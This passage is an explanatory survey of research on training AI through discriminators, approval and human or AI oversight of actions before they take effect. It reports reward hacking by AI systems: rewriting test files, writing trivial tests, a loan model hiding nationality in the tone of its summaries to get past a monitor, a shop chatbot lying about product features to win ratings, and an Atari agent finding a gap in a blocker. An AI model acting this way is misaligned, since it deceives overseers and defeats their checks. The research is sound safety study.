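The learned behaviour can also be fragile. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, tested a simulated robot hand trained with Ho and Ermon's method. When they varied the starting and goal positions slightly more than the demonstrations had, its success rate fell from about 91% to nearly 50%. Their own method, which has a more elaborate discriminator, held up much better but needed a competent expert, because a discriminator can't learn a useful standard from an expert who barely knows the job. When demonstrations for a walking robot scored 265 points, the learner scored 99, while plain copying reached 247. With demonstrations that scored 1,966 points, the learner reached 2,093 and the best copying method 1,342.

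### Multiplying a test result by a discriminator's score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, applied the idea to language models, for tasks where a program can check part of the work. The system's reward is

(1 if the output passes the test, otherwise 0) × D,

where D is the discriminator's probability that the output is human. A bug fix that passes its tests earns 0.7 if the discriminator gives it a 70% chance of being a person's work. A fix that fails earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator starts as a copy of the same language model with a classifier added. For each prompt the system writes eight outputs, and training makes it more likely to write those that scored above the group's average.

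The first task was to repair 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with a correction written by a person. Training raised the share of test programs that the system repaired from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as people's. Reinforcement learning on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the system learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Programmers generally prefer small edits because they can see what has changed. Plain imitation produced small edits that often didn't work.

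For the second task, the researchers took 25,000 popular stories from a Reddit writing forum. No program can test a story, so an AI judge compared each of the system's stories with a person's, and a win counted as a pass. When a different, stronger AI judge measured the result, the system's win rate had risen from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean parity with the human writers. Training on the first judge's verdict alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but the stories became alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which was almost unknown with the other methods. A discriminator corrects such excesses because it can use any overused feature to identify the system's stories. Since both judges were AI models, the 22% may not reflect the preferences of human readers.

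In the third task, the system had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It also received the file containing the test, which it was supposed to return unchanged with its solution. The system could cheat by rewriting the test instead of solving the puzzle. With the discriminator, the share of puzzles it actually solved rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated about 1% of the time.

The usual way to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning did far worse. The researchers first trained a system to imitate the examples, then rewarded it for passing the test, with a KL penalty for diverging from the imitator. The system cheated more than 96% of the time at both penalty strengths they tried, and also with no penalty. Damani and colleagues explain that this penalty works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A tampered test file can reuse nearly all the tokens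 of the original. For example, changing one "False" to "True" may be enough to make the test accept anything. The discriminator judges the output as a whole, so it can learn that this one change matters.

Multiplying the two scores was important here. When the researchers added them instead, a cheat that the discriminator recognised still earned about 1 for passing the test, more than an honest attempt that failed could earn. With multiplication, the same cheat earned about 0. In bug fixing, the choice made little difference because a rewritten program has no such advantage over a small correct edit.

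### Examples that contain cheating

The examples for the puzzle task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them involved cheating. Because no person supplied the examples, the result is evidence about learning against a discriminator but not about learning from people.

It is also better than the theory predicts. Suppose the system cheats in 1% of its passing answers, while 10% of the examples are cheats. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, the best possible discriminator would give a cheat a 91% probability (0.1/0.11) of coming from the examples, and an honest solution only 48% (0.9/1.89). The system would get more reward for cheating, so training would push it to cheat more often until it matched the examples.

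In the actual run, cheating increased around the thirtieth training step and then fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to classify it as the system's work. It may have continued to do so because half of the system's outputs in its training data were sampled at random from every passing answer the system had ever written, which kept cheats from the earlier burst in the data. If so, a discriminator that matched the system's current behaviour more closely might have allowed some of the cheating to return.

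### When the discriminator is the only teacher

Christiano's game has no separate test, so the closest comparison is with the runs in which Damani and colleagues rewarded the system only for convincing the discriminator. In those runs, the system made small edits and seldom cheated, but it did not repair more programs and solved few additional puzzles. The researchers' explanation is that the examples clearly show that people make small edits, whereas nothing in the text of a correction directly marks it as correct. Taylor raised a similar worry about a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content.

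A different design, in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), did improve correctness. Its discriminator, called a critic, compares an expert's answer and the system's answer to the same question side by side, as in Christiano's game. One language model serves as both system and critic. As the system, it works through a question and answers it. As the critic, it reads the question and both answers, reasons in writing, and either identifies one answer as the expert's or declares a tie.

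On the mathematics problems, the critic earned 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it did better to choose an answer only when it was more than 55% sure. The system earned 1 if the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 if the critic called a tie. Christiano's version has no ties, so the discriminator always has to guess.

The researchers first considered a critic that judges one answer at a time, as most discriminators do. This works less well as the system improves, because the critic has no expert answer to compare with. Once the system's answers are as good as the expert's, the critic can only guess. The same answer may then receive a reward of 1 one time and 0 the next, and training pushes the system in random directions. Showing the critic both answers gives it a reference point, but it would still have to guess when they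 are equally good. Letting the critic declare a tie solves this, because a tie gives a steady reward. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie in around 70% of cases.

On mathematics problems with the smallest model, the full method reached an accuracy of 41.3%. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time and to 38.6% without ties. Each figure has a standard deviation of nearly two points, so the gain from ties could be chance. The training records give clearer evidence against judging answers one at a time, because the system's reward fluctuated much more when the critic did not compare answers.

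The main results cover three tasks. In the first, the system had to make 24 out of four numbers, this time with no test file to tamper with. The second used general mathematics problems, and the third used poems.

| Task and model size | Source of the expert answers | Before training | Best alternative without a checker | Side-by-side critic | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
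| Number puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | GPT-5 | 2.0% correct | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | Published answer key | 44.2% correct | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | Human poets | 1.2% preferred to the poet's | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

The mathematics result is less surprising than it looks because most of these problems have one right answer, which the critic saw next to the system's answer. It could find a mistake by comparing the two, so it was partly checking answers. Puzzle solutions vary more, but a critic can check one with simple arithmetic. Poetry is closest to the tasks Christiano had in mind, since many different poems can be good and no program can grade them. The critic's advantage there was large, although GPT-5 was the judge and still chose the human poem three times out of four.

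The critic's ability to reason seems to explain much of the difference from the bug-fixing result. The discriminator in the bug-fixing experiment saw one output at a time and gave a probability without reasoning first. When Cai and colleagues removed their critic's written reasoning, it declared a tie every time, and the system's accuracy on mathematics dropped to 35.9%, about the same as plain imitation. The two teams used different tasks and models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a discriminator in the purchasing office should see the manager's decision and the system's together and have time to check the supplier's figures before it guesses.

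A trained critic can also be useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the system write 16 answers to each question and let the critic pick a winner in a knockout tournament. With the largest model, accuracy on mathematics rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. For poetry, the share of wins stayed at 25.0%. Christiano suggested that developers could reject actions the discriminator attributes to the system. This relies on the same ability, and the mathematics result gives it some support where answers are clearly right or wrong.

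### Length, punctuation and style

Discriminators most often fail by learning a cue unrelated to quality. *Limitation Learning* (Kasmanoff and Zalkikar, 2025) provides an early and very small example. It used Ho and Ermon's method to train a system on film dialogue, with replies of at most five tokens. The discriminator gave its best scores to replies made of a few words and a question mark, and its worst to replies made only of question marks. Some random strings of words also scored well.

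Larger models have the same problem. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length. The system changed the length of its stories, the discriminator adjusted in turn, and the stories swung between long and short. The system's stories also won fewer comparisons with the human stories during training. To fix this, the researchers had another AI model describe each story's plot, style and tone, and showed the discriminator only the description. Training became steadier and the stories improved.

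This remedy requires someone to decide what matters. Whatever the description leaves out no longer counts, whether it is the length of a story or a passage copied from a published novel. Developers who use meeting halfway face the same difficulty when they hide clues from the discriminator. In bug fixing, the researchers hid only the system's written reasoning, because the human examples contained none and the discriminator could have told the two apart by that alone.

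In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) changed the labels used to train the discriminator, which they wanted to score written reasoning in subjects from school arithmetic to medicine. They argue that a discriminator trained to accept everything from the expert and reject everything from the system mostly learns to recognise style. Generative adversarial distillation, a related method by Ye and colleagues for copying a proprietary AI model from its outputs, has the same problem.

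They therefore included the system's writing in both the good and the bad examples. A solution by the system counted as good if it reached the same final answer as the expert's, and as bad otherwise. They also introduced mistakes into expert solutions, so that the expert's style appeared in both groups too. In arithmetic, they flipped plus and minus signs or altered numbers. For the other subjects, ChatGPT wrote plausible reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

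A test on school arithmetic measured the effects of the two changes separately. The trained system solved 31% of problems when labels were based only on the source, and 56% when they were based on agreement with the expert's answer. Adding the corrupted solutions improved accuracy little further, but it made the discriminator better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. The probability that it would score a correct solution above an incorrect one was 62% with source labels, 77% with agreement labels and up to 85% with corruptions. The correlation between its score and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while the correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

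The method beat supervised imitation in seven of the nine combinations of three language models and three subjects. This count uses the best of three versions of the reward for each combination, but the simplest version, which gives one score at the end of each solution, also wins seven. The advantage was large only in school arithmetic, at about 14 to 16 percentage points. The four wins in the other two subjects were all by less than two points. People wrote the arithmetic examples, so the strongest result concerns human demonstrations.

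Agreement labels have a drawback for Christiano's justified actions. When the manager and the system both refuse the $900 monitor, their decisions agree, so the system's explanation would count as good even though the system misread the price. The discriminator would lose the distinction between sound and faulty reasons that the explanation was supposed to provide. The company could restore some of that distinction with corrupted examples, by changing a price or a date in each of the manager's notes and training the discriminator to reject the altered versions.

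Some evidence suggests that a discriminator can learn to find such errors. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single mistake into otherwise correct arithmetic and looked for the token where the discriminator's score dropped most sharply. The drop came within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. These were mechanical errors of the kind the discriminator had trained on, and they are easier to recognise than an error of judgement about a supplier.

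### Keeping the two sides in balance

All three teams working on reasoning and writing had to add mechanisms to keep training from breaking down. Each stored the system's earlier outputs and kept training the discriminator on them, much as Christiano had proposed in 2015. When Cai and colleagues trained without this store, the critic's reward began to swing violently after about 300 steps, apparently because the system was cycling through patterns that the critic had forgotten. The critic eventually declared a tie every time, and learning stopped.

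The two teams disagreed on whether the discriminator or the system needed more help. Damani and colleagues trained their discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, then paused its training whenever its accuracy on new outputs reached 80%, so that the system could catch up. Fanconi and colleagues gave theirs a 250-step head start and three updates for every one of the system's, because a discriminator that lags behind gives noisy rewards that the system can exploit. Christiano remarked that the two models should be about equally strong, but an engineer can't tell from this which of them is currently too weak.

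More detailed feedback can reduce accuracy. For one model, Fanconi and colleagues compared a single score at the end of each arithmetic solution with a separate score for every token. Accuracy was 85.8% with the single score and 38.4% with the per-token scores, far below the 70.1% from plain imitation. They attribute this to the discriminator's mistakes, which multiply when it has to judge every token. The drop was smaller for other models, and one did almost as well with per-token scores.

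Even with these precautions, Cai and colleagues saw both sides' rewards and the quality of the poems fluctuate during training on poetry, though the poems improved overall. They found no stable set of criteria behind the critic's judgements, and the critic could prefer very different answers at different times. Damani and colleagues likewise say that engineering reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

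A research team can tolerate such swings because it can keep the best version. Both Cai et al. and Fanconi et al. saved the system at intervals and chose the version that did best on separate validation questions. This requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the discriminator, such as an answer key or an outside judge. The discriminator's own accuracy is a poor substitute, because in some of Fanconi et al.'s runs it fell towards 50%, which is supposed to indicate success, while the system solved no more problems than before. A company that trained its purchasing system continuously would therefore need an independent check on the purchases, or it could start using a worse version without noticing.

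### Demonstrators who adapt, and actions that count

In all these experiments, the examples were finished before training began, so the people who made them didn't adjust their work in response to the discriminator. The studies therefore don't test meeting halfway. When the discriminator used an irrelevant clue, the researchers changed its inputs or how they labelled the data. An experiment on meeting halfway could ask story writers to revise their drafts while a discriminator scored how human each draft looked. The researchers would then measure whether the system learned more from the revised stories and whether the stories got worse.

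Live sampling would also supply examples much more slowly. The language-model studies used between about 7,000 and 130,000 examples per task. At twenty reviews a day, a purchasing manager would need 350 working days to produce the smaller number and about 26 years to produce the larger. The simulated robots needed 500, or 25 days of reviews, but they could practise in a simulator for as long as necessary. Old purchasing files could supply some of the missing examples, but they would include habits that the system can't imitate.

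The language-model methods learn by comparing 8 or 16 attempts at the same task. This is more practical with unexecuted proposals, because a company can't place the same order eight times to see which version works best. But it can have its system generate eight proposals for a request held for review, and have the discriminator compare each with the manager's one decision. The system would then learn more from each decision she makes, although it would still learn less from eight proposals for one request than from eight different requests.

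Finally, mistakes in these experiments had no serious consequences. A failed program or a dull poem can be discarded, and a simulated robot that falls over can be reset. Tampering with test files came closest to a harmful action, and the system cheated in this way more often before the discriminator learned to penalise it. Each training step in that experiment involved 1,024 outputs, so a burst of cheating in 10% of them would have meant about a hundred cheats per step. At a 1% sampling rate, the system would have carried out nearly all of them.

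## Experiments on judging actions before they are carried out

Holding back an action prevents harm only if the overseer can recognise a bad action before its effects appear. This is easy when the purchasing system proposes to pay the same invoice twice, and much harder when it proposes a three-year contract. The overseer can inspect the situation, the proposal and perhaps a justification, but there is no result yet.

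### Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues slowed down an Atari game so that a person could see each of a reinforcement learning agent's actions before it took effect. If an action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

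Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers treated certain outcomes as forbidden. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. The agent could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer only had to recognize when one was about to happen and didn't need to be skilled at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. Many bad purchases are similarly hard to catch, because no single order looks like the mistake when the budget later runs out.

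Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The researchers also tried penalties without blocking, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agents kept forgetting what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently in the Atari experiments. This suggests that a company that blocks one ruinous order and penalises the system once may not prevent the system from trying it again.

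In Road Runner, an agent can earn extra points by dying at a particular moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

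The agent could get past the Blocker without understanding it, because it tried actions at random and training reinforced those that the Blocker allowed and that scored well. Any fixed filter on a system that is still learning is subject to the same kind of search.

The other difficulty is the overseer's time, which the researchers estimate as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

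In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Starting with such an agent would have required 110 days of uninterrupted watching. A blocker therefore takes longer to train when the system is safer. If one purchase request in 10,000 led to a disastrous proposal, the manager would have to check 1.2 million requests to see 120 disastrous proposals. At ten minutes per request, that is about a hundred years of full-time work.

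Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the human time required, such as seeking out catastrophes early in training. They also suggested, but did not test, having the overseer explain what made an action catastrophic so that the Blocker could learn from fewer examples.

In robotics, human interventions have since become training data for the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one system that treats the start of a human takeover as a negative reward and another that stores the person's corrections for later training. In most such systems, the operator still has to watch, decide when to step in and work out the right correction. *UniIntervene++* gives those jobs to a second AI agent, which keeps learning alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a backup. The Atari Blocker, by contrast, stopped learning when its overseer left, so the Road Runner agent could find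 a gap and keep using it.

### Rating behaviour that never happened

A person who blocks actions has to wait for the agent to attempt something dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that avoids this wait. The system first learns a model that predicts what happens after each action. It then uses the model to generate hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from the labels, and the agent acts in the real environment only after the user is satisfied with the reward model.

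The method selects imagined sequences of behaviour in four ways. It chooses some because several reward models disagree on them, so a label will reduce the disagreement. It chooses others because they have the highest predicted reward, which exposes reward hacking before the agent can do it. It also chooses sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to check that the model identifies dangerous behaviour, and sequences that differ as much as possible from earlier examples.

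In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in one corner and then started from the opposite corner, near the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only for behaviour the agent had performed. Because the agent rarely went near the trap in training, these methods learned nothing about it, and their agents failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap.

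The users in this study were programs that knew the true reward, so the study did not show that people can judge imagined behaviour. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested that in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, with instructions to avoid its dangers. A neural network learned from their recordings to generate video of what the agent would see after any series of actions. People then spent ten hours watching short generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well things were going at each moment.

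The task was to collect three apples without falling off the edge of the arena. The ReQueST agent collected two on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three but fell more than 900 times in training, even in the best case. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, depending on the size of the arena, and all of those in training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The agent did much worse with less detailed ratings, collecting barely one apple when people could only label moments as good, unsafe or neutral.

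In a second version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because people had marked contact with the blocks as bad before it touched them.

Rahtz and colleagues say their method requires people to recognise unsafe situations when they see them, but people may not recognise tampering by a more capable system. The method also works better when danger builds up gradually. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, by contrast, is safe until the instant it opens its hand, so a rater has few nearly unsafe moments to mark.

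These raters also had an advantage over the purchasing manager because they watched a video prediction of what would happen. A proposal to pay a supplier in advance doesn't show her what would happen over the next six months. A language model could write her a forecast, but somebody would have to check that its predictions about suppliers are as accurate as the video model's predictions about apples.

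### Approving each step by foresight

Even when an overseer can judge single steps, a system may choose a harmless-looking step because it makes a later bad step easier to get away with. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Suppose the purchasing system first writes the standard that new laptops must meet, then buys the laptops, and receives a reward if they meet the standard. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward from the second, so the system can learn to write "the laptop must switch on" and buy the cheapest laptops available.

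Ordinary training chooses the action at step t to maximise the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces all the later terms with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

rₜ + approvalₜ.

The system can still work towards a distant goal, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea. They turned the idea into a training method and tested it.

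In their programming experiment, a language model first wrote ten tests for a task and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but it did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

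The loan experiment gave the model an incentive to use information it was supposed to ignore. The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the score stayed close to the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made almost no difference.

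A third experiment used a small grid world in which a camera watched a hole and ended the game once a box fell in. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed one box in front of the camera and then scored twice. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended. Even when the approval contained a lot of random noise, the researchers could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

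The approval has to come from judging the plan rather than its results. In one variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the approval depended on how well that decision turned out. The model under training soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed copy responded to the tone. Reward hacking returned even though the model still received no credit for its own later steps.

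As in Christiano's approval version, a system trained with MONA cannot learn good actions that nobody recognises as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second Go game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. They meant MONA for much more capable systems and consider it unnecessary for current ones, for which they first recommend better monitoring.

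### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained chatbots to advise customers in an online shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when an $800 television would have done scored 0.8.

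A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. When it compared them immediately after receiving the advice, training raised its satisfaction ratings while the customers' actual scores fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. This is the clearest case here of training for approval making false answers more convincing.

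The researchers then changed only what the rater knew. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS, a model predicts what will follow from the customer's decision, such as whether the television has the feature she needed. The rater sees this prediction before comparing the conversations, and so no longer has to guess the outcome from the chatbot's claims. With this change, satisfaction and actual scores rose together.

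To check the result with people, Liang and colleagues had 200 participants shop with one of the two resulting chatbots. Each participant gave one rating after deciding what to buy and another after learning how the purchase had turned out. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
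|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. Satisfaction with the one trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the customer had done. A manager who scored that chatbot's proposals before seeing any results would have learned almost nothing from her scores about how well customers would do.

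### When foresight works and when it fails

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different ways of cheating. The shop chatbot misled the rater within a single conversation, which MONA doesn't prevent, as Farquhar and colleagues say. Their theorem shows that the system loses its incentive to influence later rewards, but it keeps its incentive to influence the approval of the current step.

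The raters also had different information. In the programming experiment, the judge could compare each test with the task description. The shop's customers couldn't see the products' features, so their ratings depended on what the chatbot told them. Foresight is reasonably safe when the overseer can check the facts behind a proposal herself. For example, to check a purchasing system's claim that a supplier holds a safety certificate, she needs access to the register of certificates.

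Outcomes are useful on a different condition, that the system cannot shape them to influence the rater. In the shop, the forecast of the outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had told the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that the forecasting model can therefore be imperfect, or even the chatbot's own model of the world, without giving the chatbot an incentive to lie. In the loan variant, by contrast, the system's summary went directly to the model whose decision produced the outcome. An office that rated purchases after delivery would have the same problem if the purchasing system also wrote the delivery inspection reports.

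Farquhar and colleagues discuss the shop experiment in their own paper. They think hindsight remedies single-step reward hacking but makes the multi-step kind more likely. They expect foresight, combined with other methods against single-step cheating, to be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. The shop experiment can't settle this, because the chatbot's part ended when the customer decided, so it had no later steps to prepare for.

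A proposal that lapses after the review, as in Christiano's approval version, never has a real outcome, so the manager can only judge it by foresight or ask for a simulated outcome. The simulation should come from a source that has not read the system's justification. The office could use the outcomes of executed purchases to find out how good her foresight is.

Both teams used AI models or programs as raters during training. People took part only at the end of the shop experiment, so neither study measured how well a system trained on human foresight would behave.

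### What an equally capable reviewer can miss

Taylor's example of a plagiarised novel shows that, to judge a system's output, even a reviewer more capable than the system may need to know how the output was produced. AI safety researchers call this the informed oversight problem.

In the loan experiment, for example, the monitor that read the summaries was a fixed copy of the same kind of language model as the one in training, and it could read everything the model wrote. It looked for any mention of nationality, including implicit ones. Its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the tone of the summaries conveyed the nationality to the next step. In one application, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary said that this was a very low ratio of debt to income, but when it described her as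 English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Either remark might pass in isolation, so the code is visible only when the two summaries are compared.

Farquhar and colleagues could make this comparison because they could rerun the system with one detail changed. The purchasing office's manager could practically do the same by changing the supplier's name on a sampled request, having the system propose again, and seeing whether its reasoning changes, though it is hard to know which detail to change.

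Training a system on the manager's approval rewards it for persuasive justifications, whether or not they are true. This is a problem for the seemingly more direct solution of having the system report how it reached its proposal. Farquhar and colleagues allow the system to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

### Explanations, evidence and verdicts

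Several recent studies have measured what happens when people review answers with AI help. The usual worry is over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or delegating a decision to it when that is inappropriate. Help improves the final decisions only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. Suppose the purchasing manager, working alone, judges 80 of 100 sampled proposals correctly. If good advice corrects 12 of her mistakes and bad advice leads her to reverse 4 correct judgements, she ends up with 88 correct. If bad advice leads her to reverse 12 instead, she ends up with 80, the same as without help.

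In a legal task, people clearly gained more from an AI assistant's good advice than they lost to its bad advice. A court can give a default judgment against someone who never responded to a claim, but a reviewer first has to check that the claim meets a list of requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people without help were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them.

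Results are less encouraging when the AI is unsure, which is when a human reviewer would be most useful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of helping people check factual claims on which the AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's verdict did not raise overall accuracy, because it helped when the verdict was right but hurt when it was wrong. The best method left out the verdict and showed only search results and the evidence the AI had collected. Accuracy then rose from 61.5% to 79.3% on claims where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall on the others. The researchers suggest that the evidence may be sound and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

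*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The AI was wrong on 76 of 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Seeing its output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where it was right and had no significant effect where it was wrong. The researchers attribute this difference to over-reliance, though even a careful reader would benefit more from right answers than from wrong ones. Their stronger evidence is that participants adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not.

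Explanations can have a similar effect to verdicts. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers against a document. Some had only the document, some also received passages retrieved from it, and others received an explanation written by a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking faster, but explanations led people to trust the answers more, so they were worse at noticing wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks. For complicated checks, the researchers thought that sending people to the full document might be more accurate.

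People can also doubt an AI's work too much. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Participants looked for errors in plans and drafts written by an AI. The tasks made a large difference, and participants were more likely to judge correctly when the AI's work contained errors than when it had none. An overseer who objects to sound orders also does damage, because under Christiano's approval procedure a challenged order does not go out.

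Training can help some reviewers. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had people answer selected questions with an AI's help and then showed them who had been right. The participants wrote down a rule for when to trust the AI. About half worked out where it tended to fail, and their later answers improved. The AI in this study did not change, whereas a purchasing system that trains continuously could stop making the mistakes the manager has learned to expect and start making others.

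These findings favour attaching evidence to a proposal, such as the competing quotes and the supplier's entry in the company register, over attaching a paragraph that argues for approval. They don't apply directly to the imitation version, where the justification goes to the discriminator. For the approval version, they suggest that the reviewer should look at the evidence and form her own view before she reads the system's case. None of these results comes from a system trained for months on the same reviewer's approval, and the shop experiment gives reason to expect worse results from one.

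### AI supervisors and irreversible actions

People are too slow to check every action of a busy system, but another AI model may be fast enough. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in a simulated back office for an online shop, a setting close to the purchasing example. AI agents answered customers, issued refunds, cancelled recalled orders and corrected stock records. The rules contained traps, such as an outdated refund policy next to the current one and a dully titled memo that changed the promised delivery dates.

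Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervisor model saw everything the agent had done so far and the agent's next action. The supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run, and it wasn't told whether the run would fail. Of the 87 runs, 62 had ended in failure and 25 in success, and each run had an average of 17 such decisions.

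Canale and Soulis scored each intervention by its consequences. They restored the office to its exact state before the action, carried out the supervisor's replacement action, and let the same agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action. They measured the intervention's effect as the difference between the two success rates, so a supervisor gets no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway.

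| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Effect on success in failing runs | Succeeding runs in which it intervened | Effect on success in succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0.0 points |
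| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0.0 points |

The supervisors almost always intervened in failing runs, and most of them seldom intervened in good ones. They were much worse at choosing the right moment and the right replacement. Even with the best supervisor, about half of the continuations failed. Unnecessary interventions did no harm on average, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. Canale and Soulis nevertheless deducted five points for every intervention, and the supervisors ranked in the same order at every penalty tested between zero and twenty. The two leading supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (a small model with freely available weights), scored too closely to separate. They wrote far more at each decision than the other three, so longer deliberation may explain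 part of their lead.

A confident correction can still make an agent more likely to fail. The researchers also gave failed runs to 13 models and asked each to name the decisive mistake and replace one action. In one run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. Nine models rewrote the agent's final email. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in four or five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five with its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent had succeeded in three out of five continuations with the original refund, but it failed in all five with the new amount.

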